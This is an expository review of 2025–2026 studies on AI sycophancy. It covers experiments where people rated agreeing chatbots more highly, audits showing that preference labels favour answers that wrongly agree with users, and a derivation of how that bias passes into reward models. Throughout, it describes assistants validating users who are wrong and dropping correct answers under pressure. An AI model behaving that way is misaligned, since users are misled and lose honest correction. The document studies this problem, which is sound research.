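*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. In all four disputes, the vote had gone against the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

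People rated the agreeing replies more highly in every experiment. The table gives the advantage in points, on scales that run up to seven.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
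| Likelihood of using it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The imagined disputes come closest to measuring agreement bias, because Reddit voters had judged the user to be in the wrong. Participants in these experiments resembled independent labellers told to put themselves in the user's place. People discussing their own conflicts were more like author-labellers, but nobody else knew who had been at fault, so some of the agreement may have been deserved.

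The real conflicts produced the smallest advantage for the agreeing chatbot, but they should have produced the largest if agreement bias rises when a person's own conduct is at issue. This isn't a fair test of the prediction, though, because reading one reply differs from holding a conversation, and the imagined cases were selected so that the poster was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also varied how the replies sounded and who had supposedly written them. A warm, human-like style didn't reliably change the quality ratings. Participants trusted the integrity of an agreeing chatbot more than that of a disagreeing one, but the warm style narrowed this gap by 0.57 points. When participants believed that a person had written a reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher than when they believed an AI had written the same words. No personal trait that the researchers measured, including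 agreeableness and attitudes to AI, reliably changed how much agreement raised the ratings.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. Participants may therefore have rated the agreeing chatbot higher because they rewarded agreement, penalized disapproval, or did some of each.

### An assistant that argues back

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with three altered versions of it. They told the first, "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. They told the second to agree gently with the user and the third to agree strongly.

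In automated tests, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view on 55 per cent of a set of questions, the ordinary one on 72 per cent and the strongly agreeing one on 90 per cent, where 50 per cent would be neutral. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 82 per cent of questions, the ordinary one on 60 per cent, the gently agreeing one on 45 per cent and the strongly agreeing one on 9 per cent.

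Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective assistant 0.71 to 0.81 points lower on respect than each of the others, and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. They also rated it 0.52 points lower on trust than the ordinary assistant.

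People rated the ordinary assistant as highly as the two agreeing versions. They rated the assistant that argued with them lower, but did not give higher ratings to one that would abandon almost any correct answer under pressure.

The results do not show that participants preferred falsehoods, because the policy questions have no agreed answers and the accuracy figures come from separate tests that no participant saw. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. The objective assistant may have received low marks for respect because it was curt, or because people find even polite disagreement disrespectful.

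In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about being sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People given the objective assistant added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for those given the gently agreeing one. An AI grader rated the finished emails equally good. The ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust come from the policy discussions, so they don't show whether people mind blunt criticism less when they can still revise a draft.

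### Agreement compared with neutrality

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing chatbot or a neutral one. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had a model draft each reply and then remove anything validating. The agreeing chatbot scored higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54), for recognising the person's strengths (0.73) and for giving them certainty about what to do (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

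Agreement therefore raised some ratings even when the alternative didn't disapprove. The benefit was feeling supported rather than being better informed. Novelty doesn't explain the effect, because in a three-week study with 1,364 participants, people with an agreeing chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with a neutral one, and the difference grew. The researchers had chosen topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

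On a less personal topic, people trusted a balanced chatbot at least as much as one that agreed with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth can help environmental protection. One chatbot always supported the student's view, one always opposed it, and one offered an argument on each side. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the supportive one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot's score differed reliably from the others.

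With fewer than 30 students per group, the gap between the balanced and supportive chatbots could easily be chance. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.75 points in favour of the balanced chatbot to 0.11 in favour of the supportive one, so a large preference for agreement is unlikely. But the trust questions partly measured whether the chatbot seemed objective, which favours one that gives both sides. The students also answered them only after a further discussion with a person who argued against them, so those with the balanced chatbot may have been grateful for the preparation.

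Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, but 59 per cent of them changed their stated position after talking to it, compared with 31 per cent for the balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for the supportive one. Guess and Coppock similarly found that people's views on the death penalty moved towards evidence that they rated as poor. Some of the distrust, however, arose because the opposing chatbot had to contradict whatever the student said, so it switched sides when a student came to agree with it.

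### Agreement, flattery and enthusiasm

A chatbot told to agree usually also flatters and sounds pleased to be talking. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures these qualities separately. In two of its studies, with 291 and 295 participants, people read a conversation between someone else and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on eight statements. The answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

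| Perceived quality of the chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

*Each cell gives the results of the two studies in order.*

Onlookers trusted an enthusiastic chatbot more and a fawning one less, while agreement seemed to make no difference. But agreement and fawning tended to occur together, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.49 in the two studies, so a dislike of fawning may have hidden a liking for agreement. In a rough adjustment based on the published correlations, chatbots that seemed to agree more earned somewhat more trust than others that seemed equally fawning and enthusiastic, with standardised coefficients of about 0.20 and 0.14. The adjusted coefficients for quality of information are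 about 0.10 in both studies, too small to distinguish from zero.

These are correlations between impressions reported by the same person, so the causation may partly run in the other direction. A reader who distrusts a chatbot for some other reason may decide that its compliments are excessive. Still, the correlations suggest that a labeller could reject the more flattering of two answers but reward agreement. An answer that told the cook she was right about searing, without calling her a culinary genius, might do best.

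### Rating one assistant and choosing between answers

In most of these experiments, each participant rated only one chatbot. Someone who talks only to an agreeing assistant may rate it highly without knowing what correction she missed. A labeller sees both steak answers and can tell that they contradict each other. That might prompt her to ask which is true, or it might make the agreeing answer more attractive by contrast. We can't tell from a half-point gap between two groups' ratings how often a person who saw both would pick the agreeing one. The feedback experiments are another reason for caution, because people's choices and ratings didn't always favour the same motive.

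Ibrahim and colleagues did ask people to choose between chatbots. In their experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. Each person then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

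Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles preference labeling, but participants were choosing which chatbot to talk to for the rest of a conversation. Their stated reasons suggest that they might choose differently if a developer asked which answer was more accurate.

### What makes the preference stronger or weaker

Psychological theory makes predictions about when agreement bias should rise and fall, but the chatbot experiments test few of them.

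| Condition | How researchers studied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or machine-like style | Randomised | No reliable change in quality ratings |
| Reply supposedly from a person or an AI | Randomised | Higher ratings for the supposed person |
| Order of trying three chatbots | Randomised | No advantage from coming first |
| User's personality and attitude to AI | Compared afterwards | No reliable change in the effect of agreement on ratings |
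| Personal or impersonal topic | Compared only between experiments | Agreement seems to help more on personal topics |
| Practical consequences | Compared only between experiments | Unclear |
| Certainty or commitment before the conversation | Not tested as a cause of higher ratings | Unknown |
| A recent challenge, or haste | Not tested | Unknown |

**Personal topics.** People preferred an agreeing chatbot to a neutral one when they discussed their own problems, but not when they discussed economic growth. That fits the prediction that people want more agreement about themselves. But the experiments also differed in almost everything else, including the country, the model and the questions people answered. Within the choice experiment, the preference for the agreeing chatbot didn't vary reliably with the subject people brought, but every subject was personal. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*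 did assign readers to personal or moral conversations. The difference in uncritical agreement between the agreeing and challenging chatbots seemed larger in the moral conversations, but that result concerns how visible agreement is, not how much people like it.

A better experiment would use the same chatbot and rating questions for everyone, and randomly assign people to ask about their own essay or someone else's.

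**Consequences for a decision.** In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. In 24 of the 30, the decision could affect participants' payment or workload. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot for some decisions, to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning for others, and to no chatbot for the rest.

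The ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's side, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting their leaning. For the more agreeing version, the figure was 77 per cent. On five-point scales, people rated the more agreeing chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Usefulness ratings differed more between the newer and older of two underlying models, by 0.18 points.

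Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't show whether having money at stake made people care less for agreement, as accuracy motivation predicts, because every participant had money at stake and the researchers didn't randomise the stakes. Naveed and Fain also found no gain from extra agreement, in discussions where nothing was at stake. A simpler explanation for both results is that ordinary assistants already agree about as much as most people like. Neither result contradicts the penalty for open disagreement, because Conlon and Schwardmann had no chatbot that took the other side.

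Mostly supportive advice can still inform people. Participants who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than after talking to nobody. Those who talked to the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. The more agreeing chatbot brought opposing participants' choices almost no closer together. The ordinary chatbot affected choices similarly in moral and non-moral decisions, and in financial and non-financial ones. People asked for a chat more often when a decision had a correct answer and less often for moral decisions, which suggests that they mainly wanted help getting the decision right.

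**Prior certainty.** Theories differ on whether confident people want more agreement or less, and these experiments don't settle this. Naveed and Fain asked people how confident they were before each discussion, but used the answers to measure changes in confidence. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective assistant and in 4 per cent of those with the ordinary one.

Certainty may make people want agreement, but it may also result from agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement can make people more certain even when they don't want confirmation. Suppose 100 people each think that rule A is 60 per cent likely to be true and rule B 40 per cent likely. Sixty of them tell a chatbot that they think A is true, and the other 40 say B. The chatbot then gives each person an example that the rule they named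 would produce. One type of example makes up 80 per cent of those produced by rule A but only 20 per cent of those produced by rule B.

On average, 56 people (48 who named A and 8 who named B) will see the type of example that favours A. If they treat it as independent evidence, they should now think A is 86 per cent likely. The other 44 should lower their estimate for A to 27 per cent, which makes them 73 per cent sure of B. The average estimate for A is still 60 per cent, so the group has learned nothing about which rule is true, but everyone is surer than before. Someone who keeps naming the same rule will keep getting examples that fit it and become even more certain.

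Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. With an ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about what examples to give, only 5.9 per cent did. Yet this group's confidence rose about as much as it did among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

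A user can therefore feel that she has learned something from a conversation, and sincerely rate the assistant as informative, when it has only repeated her own idea. Her rating would look as if she wanted confirmation, even though she didn't. Similarly, a correlation between certainty and high ratings for an agreeing chatbot wouldn't show that people who are already certain want more agreement, because the agreement might have made them certain.

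### Whether people notice the agreement they reward

People can spot agreement when they look for it. Onlookers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* saw far more uncritical agreement in chatbots told to agree than in those told to challenge, by 2.17 standard deviations in one study. But they were reading someone else's conversation and answering questions specifically about uncritical agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants talked to the chatbot themselves, and those it agreed with often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", as one would expect of people who thought they were right.

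If people reward agreement only because they fail to notice it, pointing it out should lower their ratings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each talked to an agreeing chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

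Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity (*d* = −0.18 for the shorter one and −0.16 for the longer), its perceived objectivity (−0.11 for each), and people's willingness to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). Only the longer warning reliably lowered the rated quality of the responses (−0.14). These effects are small, and some of them may come from participants giving the answers that the banner seemed to suggest.

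The warnings didn't make people feel less understood, and feeling understood was one of the main reasons people gave for choosing an agreeing chatbot. The warnings also didn't reliably make people less convinced they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise. Everyone in the experiment talked to an agreeing chatbot, so it can't show whether a warning would lead anyone to choose a disagreeing one. A warned labeller might rate the agreeing answer as slightly less objective but still believe it, and so prefer it to the correction.

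## Audits of existing preference datasets

Preference datasets, unlike the chatbot experiments, record choices that labellers made during real data collection. Researchers can compare the preferred and rejected answers to check which agreed more with the user.

A model can become sycophantic before preference training, so sycophancy in the finished model doesn't show that its preference labels were biased. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each training stage and found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

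### Anthropic's helpfulness labels

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the labeller's choice from a weighted sum of the features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly on held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

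With other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

Other features are rarely equal in a mixed comparison. If the cook is wrong about searing, matching her belief helps the answer that agrees with her, but being less truthful hurts it. The regression doesn't account for whether the user was right, so it can't show which effect is stronger when they conflict. GPT-4's questions about agreement also covered preferences, so an answer that gave a vegetarian the meatless recipe she wanted could count as agreeing with her.

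In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether labellers prefer answers that agree with a misconception to answers that correct it. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how probable the assistant Claude 2 rated each one. The easiest group included the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest included the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five independent labellers then compared it with a correction that explained the error.

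The labellers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They couldn't look anything up, so the decline seems to come more from a lack of knowledge than from a wish for confirmation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true. The hardest group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which a well-informed labeller might accept.

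Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human helpfulness labels, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The comparison with explained corrections is a fairer test of whether the model favours agreement, because a bare correction may score low for being unhelpful.

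### Warmth and hedging in personal advice

Many people ask assistants for advice on questions that have no factually correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (*Social Sycophancy*, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. They used GPT-4o to check whether each answer reassured the user emotionally, hedged its advice, suggested only ways of coping, or accepted the assumptions in the question.

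Preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to offer reassurance and to hedge. They were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to suggest only ways of coping. Of these measures, accepting assumptions is the closest to agreement bias. In one example, a longboarder who has had several bad falls asks how to become more fearless. An answer that accepts the assumption offers tips, while one that questions it suggests that the fear is healthy. Labellers seem to have favoured a gentle manner, but the comparison gives no evidence that they favoured answers that accepted the user's assumptions. Some of the labels weren't human, since 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI.

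*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, also concludes that preference datasets reward what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found across four datasets as statistically significant but small.

*FIGS* (2026) later criticised the measure of reassurance because it responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even in an answer that goes on to disagree. An answer that told the cook her frustration with dry steaks was understandable, and then corrected her, could count as sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that AI judges sometimes mistakenly counted sympathy for someone else in the user's story as validation of the user.

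### Three datasets with different labellers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues went further by judging whether the user deserved agreement. They audited HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose labellers were in different situations.

HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's paid workers, who wrote their own messages and chose the more helpful and honest answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) puts the whole dataset, including a portion on harmlessness, at about 169,000 conversations. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a prompt, read two answers, usually from different models, and vote for the better one. In both datasets, the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers, but an Arena user is more likely to have a real question.

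The Community Alignment labellers came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were told to follow their own opinions and preferences. They chose among four answers. The researchers generated these by telling a single model to write responses representing diverse values. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, at least ten people labelled each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. Those sets account for at least a tenth of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, and most of the labels on them must have come from people who had not written the prompt.

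### Grading the answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, leaving about 41,800. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then classified each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values.

Next, the grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The steps in between included asking clarifying questions, staying neutral and leaving out a relevant concern. The grader would mark the cook's claim invalid, give a 6 to the answer that says she is right, and give the correction a score near 0.

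The agreeability gap compares these scores within each pair. The grader also flagged an answer for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. An answer could be flagged without saying that the cook was right, for example if it gave her a searing time and ignored her remark about juices. For Community Alignment, the researchers paired the chosen answer with each of the three rejected ones, producing 32,891 pairs.

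### What the ties hide

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeing | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeing | Agreeability gap | Wins for the more agreeing answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

A tie here means the two answers had the same agreeability score, so the labeller's choice carries no information about agreement. Leaving out ties removes the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because its answers differed in agreeability more often.

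Community Alignment still has the weakest preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-labellers would predict this, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, answers and topics. Language doesn't explain it, since the gap was just 0.7 per cent among the English examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that labellers chose the single most agreeing of the four answers only 5.3 per cent of the time. This is not strong evidence against bias, because choosing at random would produce at most 25 per cent, and far less given the many ties.

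These gaps include cases where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. A better test for agreement bias uses only the pairs in which the grader flagged just one of the two answers for inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Only the preferred answer wrongly agreed | Only the rejected answer wrongly agreed | Wins for the answer that wrongly agreed | Wins for the answer that wrongly challenged |
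|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% | 39% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, leaving out pairs in which both answers or neither had the fault.*

Of every 1,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, about 848 had the same flag on both answers. In the other 152, the answer that wrongly agreed won 88 times and lost 64. The difference is just over two percentage points of all pairs, compared with about 15 points if labellers had chosen wrongful agreement at every opportunity. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate is 56 to 60 per cent in HH-RLHF and 53 to 57 per cent in Chatbot Arena, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result.

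In many pairs, labellers had no correction to choose. In a large subset of the HH-RLHF and Arena pairs, the grader flagged 42 per cent of answers for inappropriate agreement. Few pairs had only one flagged answer, so both answers must have been flagged in roughly a third of the pairs.

Labellers in Community Alignment chose the wrongly agreeing answer 50 per cent of the time. This is better than 58 per cent but still too high, because labellers who recognised and valued corrections would choose it much less often. These labels give a reward model almost no training signal to score either answer higher.

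The last column of the table covers the opposite fault, strongly challenging a correct claim. Labellers in all three datasets tended to reject such answers, and Arena users rejected them about three times in four. If labellers cared only about accuracy, they would reject both faults. HH-RLHF labellers preferred the answer that was easier on the user 59 per cent of the time when the other answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, and 58 per cent of the time when the easier answer wrongly agreed with the user. They seem to have barely distinguished between users who were right and users who were wrong. Arena users distinguished between them better, at 74 and 55 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the two faults arise on different prompts, and an answer that attacks a correct claim may be poor in other ways.

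Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that labellers often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, and they are right that this weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. But when two answers differed in that one wrongly agreed with the user, labellers in two of the three datasets still chose that answer more often than not. The researchers trained no model on these labels, so they couldn't measure how much a win rate of 58 per cent would affect one.

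### Users who seem closed to disagreement

The grader also rated how open each user seemed to disagreement. It rated openness as low if the user was defensive or treated the matter as settled, and high if the user invited criticism.

| Claim and apparent openness | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, low | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
| Valid, high | +13.9% | +13.4% | +3.2% |
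| Contested, low | +19.5% | +18.8% | +6.2% |
| Contested, medium | +11.7% | +6.0% | +11.6% |
| Unverifiable, low | +5.6% | +17.2% | −1.4% |
| Unverifiable, high | +8.4% | +5.3% | −0.9% |
| Invalid, high | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |
| Unsupported, high | +9.3% | +13.8% | −2.0% |

*Each cell gives the agreeability gap.*

The more agreeing answer generally won by a wider margin when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The table allows three comparisons between less and more open users, and the pattern holds in all three for Chatbot Arena, two for HH-RLHF and one for Community Alignment. When Arena users made a false claim but invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeing answer.

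One would expect that ordering if the labeller's own openness mattered. The grader infers openness from the prompt, and the prompt is most likely to reveal the labeller's attitude in Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. A paid worker can write a defensive message without feeling defensive, and someone labelling a stranger's message may be in a different mood from its author. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in the labeller's state as a separate source of bias from sycophancy, which concerns how an answer relates to the user's beliefs.

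The evidence is only suggestive, because defensive messages may also differ in subject or in the kind of answer they get, and independent labellers may simply want to be gentle with an upset user.

### High stakes

In this audit, "stakes" means the harm a mistaken answer could do to the user. Stakes are low for a matter of taste that the user can easily reverse, and high for a danger to health or a large financial loss.

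The agreeability gap rose from 7.8 per cent at low stakes to 16.3 per cent at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 per cent in HH-RLHF. It changed little in Community Alignment, from 1.0 to 1.8 per cent.

Accuracy motivation predicts a fall, so only the HH-RLHF result fits. The rise in Arena is hard for the theory to explain because Arena users were more likely than paid workers to have a personal stake in the answer. Arena users may also have wanted one particular answer more strongly, like the smokers reading about cancer. The paid workers had been asked to reward honesty and may have taken that more seriously when a mistake looked dangerous.

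Neither explanation has been tested. The figures for stakes aren't broken down by topic or by whether the user was right, so high-stakes prompts in Arena may have included more moral disputes or more valid claims. As in the selective exposure experiments, though, higher stakes didn't reliably make people more even-handed.

### Claims about morals and about oneself

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
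|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unsupported, user's view of themselves | Too few pairs | Too few pairs | −7.7% |

*Each cell gives the agreeability gap.*

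If people want more agreement about themselves, the gap should be larger for claims about their own actions or work than for factual claims. Among valid claims, the gap was about the same or slightly smaller. This is a weak test because agreeing with a valid claim is not a fault.

On contested questions, the gap was larger for moral and interpersonal claims than for factual ones in all three datasets. Defence motivation predicts this for issues tied to lasting values. But the moral and interpersonal claims also include users' accounts of their own quarrels, where users may be protecting their self-image as well as a principle.

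Arena users favoured agreement most strongly when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For example, a user might say that a flatmate's untidiness justifies reading her diary, then vote for the answer that agrees with him. In HH-RLHF, the gap for the same category is only 3.4 per cent, so the subject alone doesn't produce the effect. The categories are also imprecise, because the average message contained more than two claims and each example took the validity of its worst one. A message with a false date and a reasonable complaint about a sister might therefore count as an invalid moral claim.

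Community Alignment labellers penalised agreement with unsupported claims that users made about themselves. Disagreement can also be flattering, such as when a user writes "I'm a terrible mother". The audit doesn't separate inflated self-views from harsh ones, so the result fits a preference for either correction or praise.

The −7.7 per cent may also be mostly noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each category had more than 100 pairs. If this category had just over 100, and 40 per cent of them were not ties, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The true margin would be wider, because each choice among four answers produces three pairs with the same winner.

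Among American labellers in Community Alignment, the gap was −14.2 per cent for contested claims about oneself and +10.1 per cent for false factual claims. Each figure is based on only about a hundred choices. If the figures hold up, the same group of labellers can disfavour agreement on one subject and favour it on another, and an average near zero would hide both effects.

### How far to trust the graders

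To check the main grader, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade many of the same pairs. They measured agreement between graders with kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was between 0.29 and 0.41 for judgments of which answer was more agreeing, or whether the two were tied, and any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54 to 61 per cent of pairs. Kappa was somewhat higher, between 0.39 and 0.52, for judgments of inappropriate agreement.

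The three graders agreed more closely on the averages than on individual verdicts. Their estimates of the agreeability gap ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 per cent in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 per cent in Chatbot Arena, and from 1.5 to 3.4 per cent in Community Alignment. All three found the smallest gap in Community Alignment, but the order of the other two is uncertain because Claude's grades gave Arena a larger gap than HH-RLHF. Even in Community Alignment, the answer that agreed more won 56 per cent of untied pairs by Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades and 52 per cent by the main grader's.

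Random grading errors would make the bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that, in pairs where only one answer wrongly agrees, a grader identifies that answer 80 per cent of the time and picks the other one the rest of the time. A true win rate of 63 per cent for the wrongly agreeing answers would then appear as about 58 per cent (0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 37).

Systematic grading errors could exaggerate this result. When three of the researchers labelled 299 answers themselves, the grading method matched their majority verdict on 92 per cent. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged an answer that most of them considered acceptable. Some of the winning answers counted as wrongly agreeing may therefore have been right to agree. The researchers repeated the agreeability comparison with the other graders, but not the comparison of win rates for flagged answers, which is more sensitive to this error.

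Differences in quality are harder to rule out. Arena's two answers usually come from different models, and the model that writes more clearly may also agree more. A voter who cared only about clarity would then appear to prefer agreement. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an earlier audit of HH-RLHF, found quality problems in that dataset too. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for how well written, informative and friendly the answers were, but not for whether the user was right, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues adjusted for whether the user was right but not for those qualities. A regression that adjusted for quality and estimated the effect of agreement separately for right and wrong users would test agreement bias better than either study.

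Even that regression would not show why labellers chose as they did. Community Alignment could help, because its labellers explained 44 per cent of their choices in their own words. Some explanations might show that a labeller shared the user's mistake or thought a correction unkind. They would be less useful for detecting a wish for confirmation, which labellers may not notice in themselves.

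## How a small bias in labels changes a trained model

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, when only one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, labelers chose that answer 58 per cent of the time. A bias of that size might fade or grow during training. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when it grows, following it from the labels to the reward model and then to the assistant.

### From labels to reward

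The formula that links a reward model's scores to labellers' choices is called the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers score *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a labeller prefers *a* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

If the scores are equal, *a* wins 50 per cent of the time. A lead of 1 raises this to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Conversely, if *a* wins with probability P, its lead is ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of P. A win rate of 58 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 0.32.

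Shapira and colleagues measure bias on a prompt that contains a false claim, such as the cook's. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with her and those that correct her. For each pair with one answer of each kind, they calculate the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. Their measure of bias, *B*, is the average of these log-odds, with more weight given to answers that the model is more likely to write.

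They prove that *B* equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections. If *B* is positive, the reward model favours agreement on that prompt. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and labellers whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Real choices may not follow the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, three of which beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. *B* is 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. The sign of *B* still reliably predicts whether the rewards favour agreement or correction if *B* is large compared with the formula's errors. For example, if actual and predicted win rates in mixed comparisons all lie between 25 and 75 per cent, and the predictions are wrong by five percentage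 points on average, any *B* above 0.27 guarantees a reward for agreement. A win rate of 58 per cent in every comparison would just pass that test, but 55 per cent would not.

### From reward to behaviour

When training strikes the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(*β* × reward)

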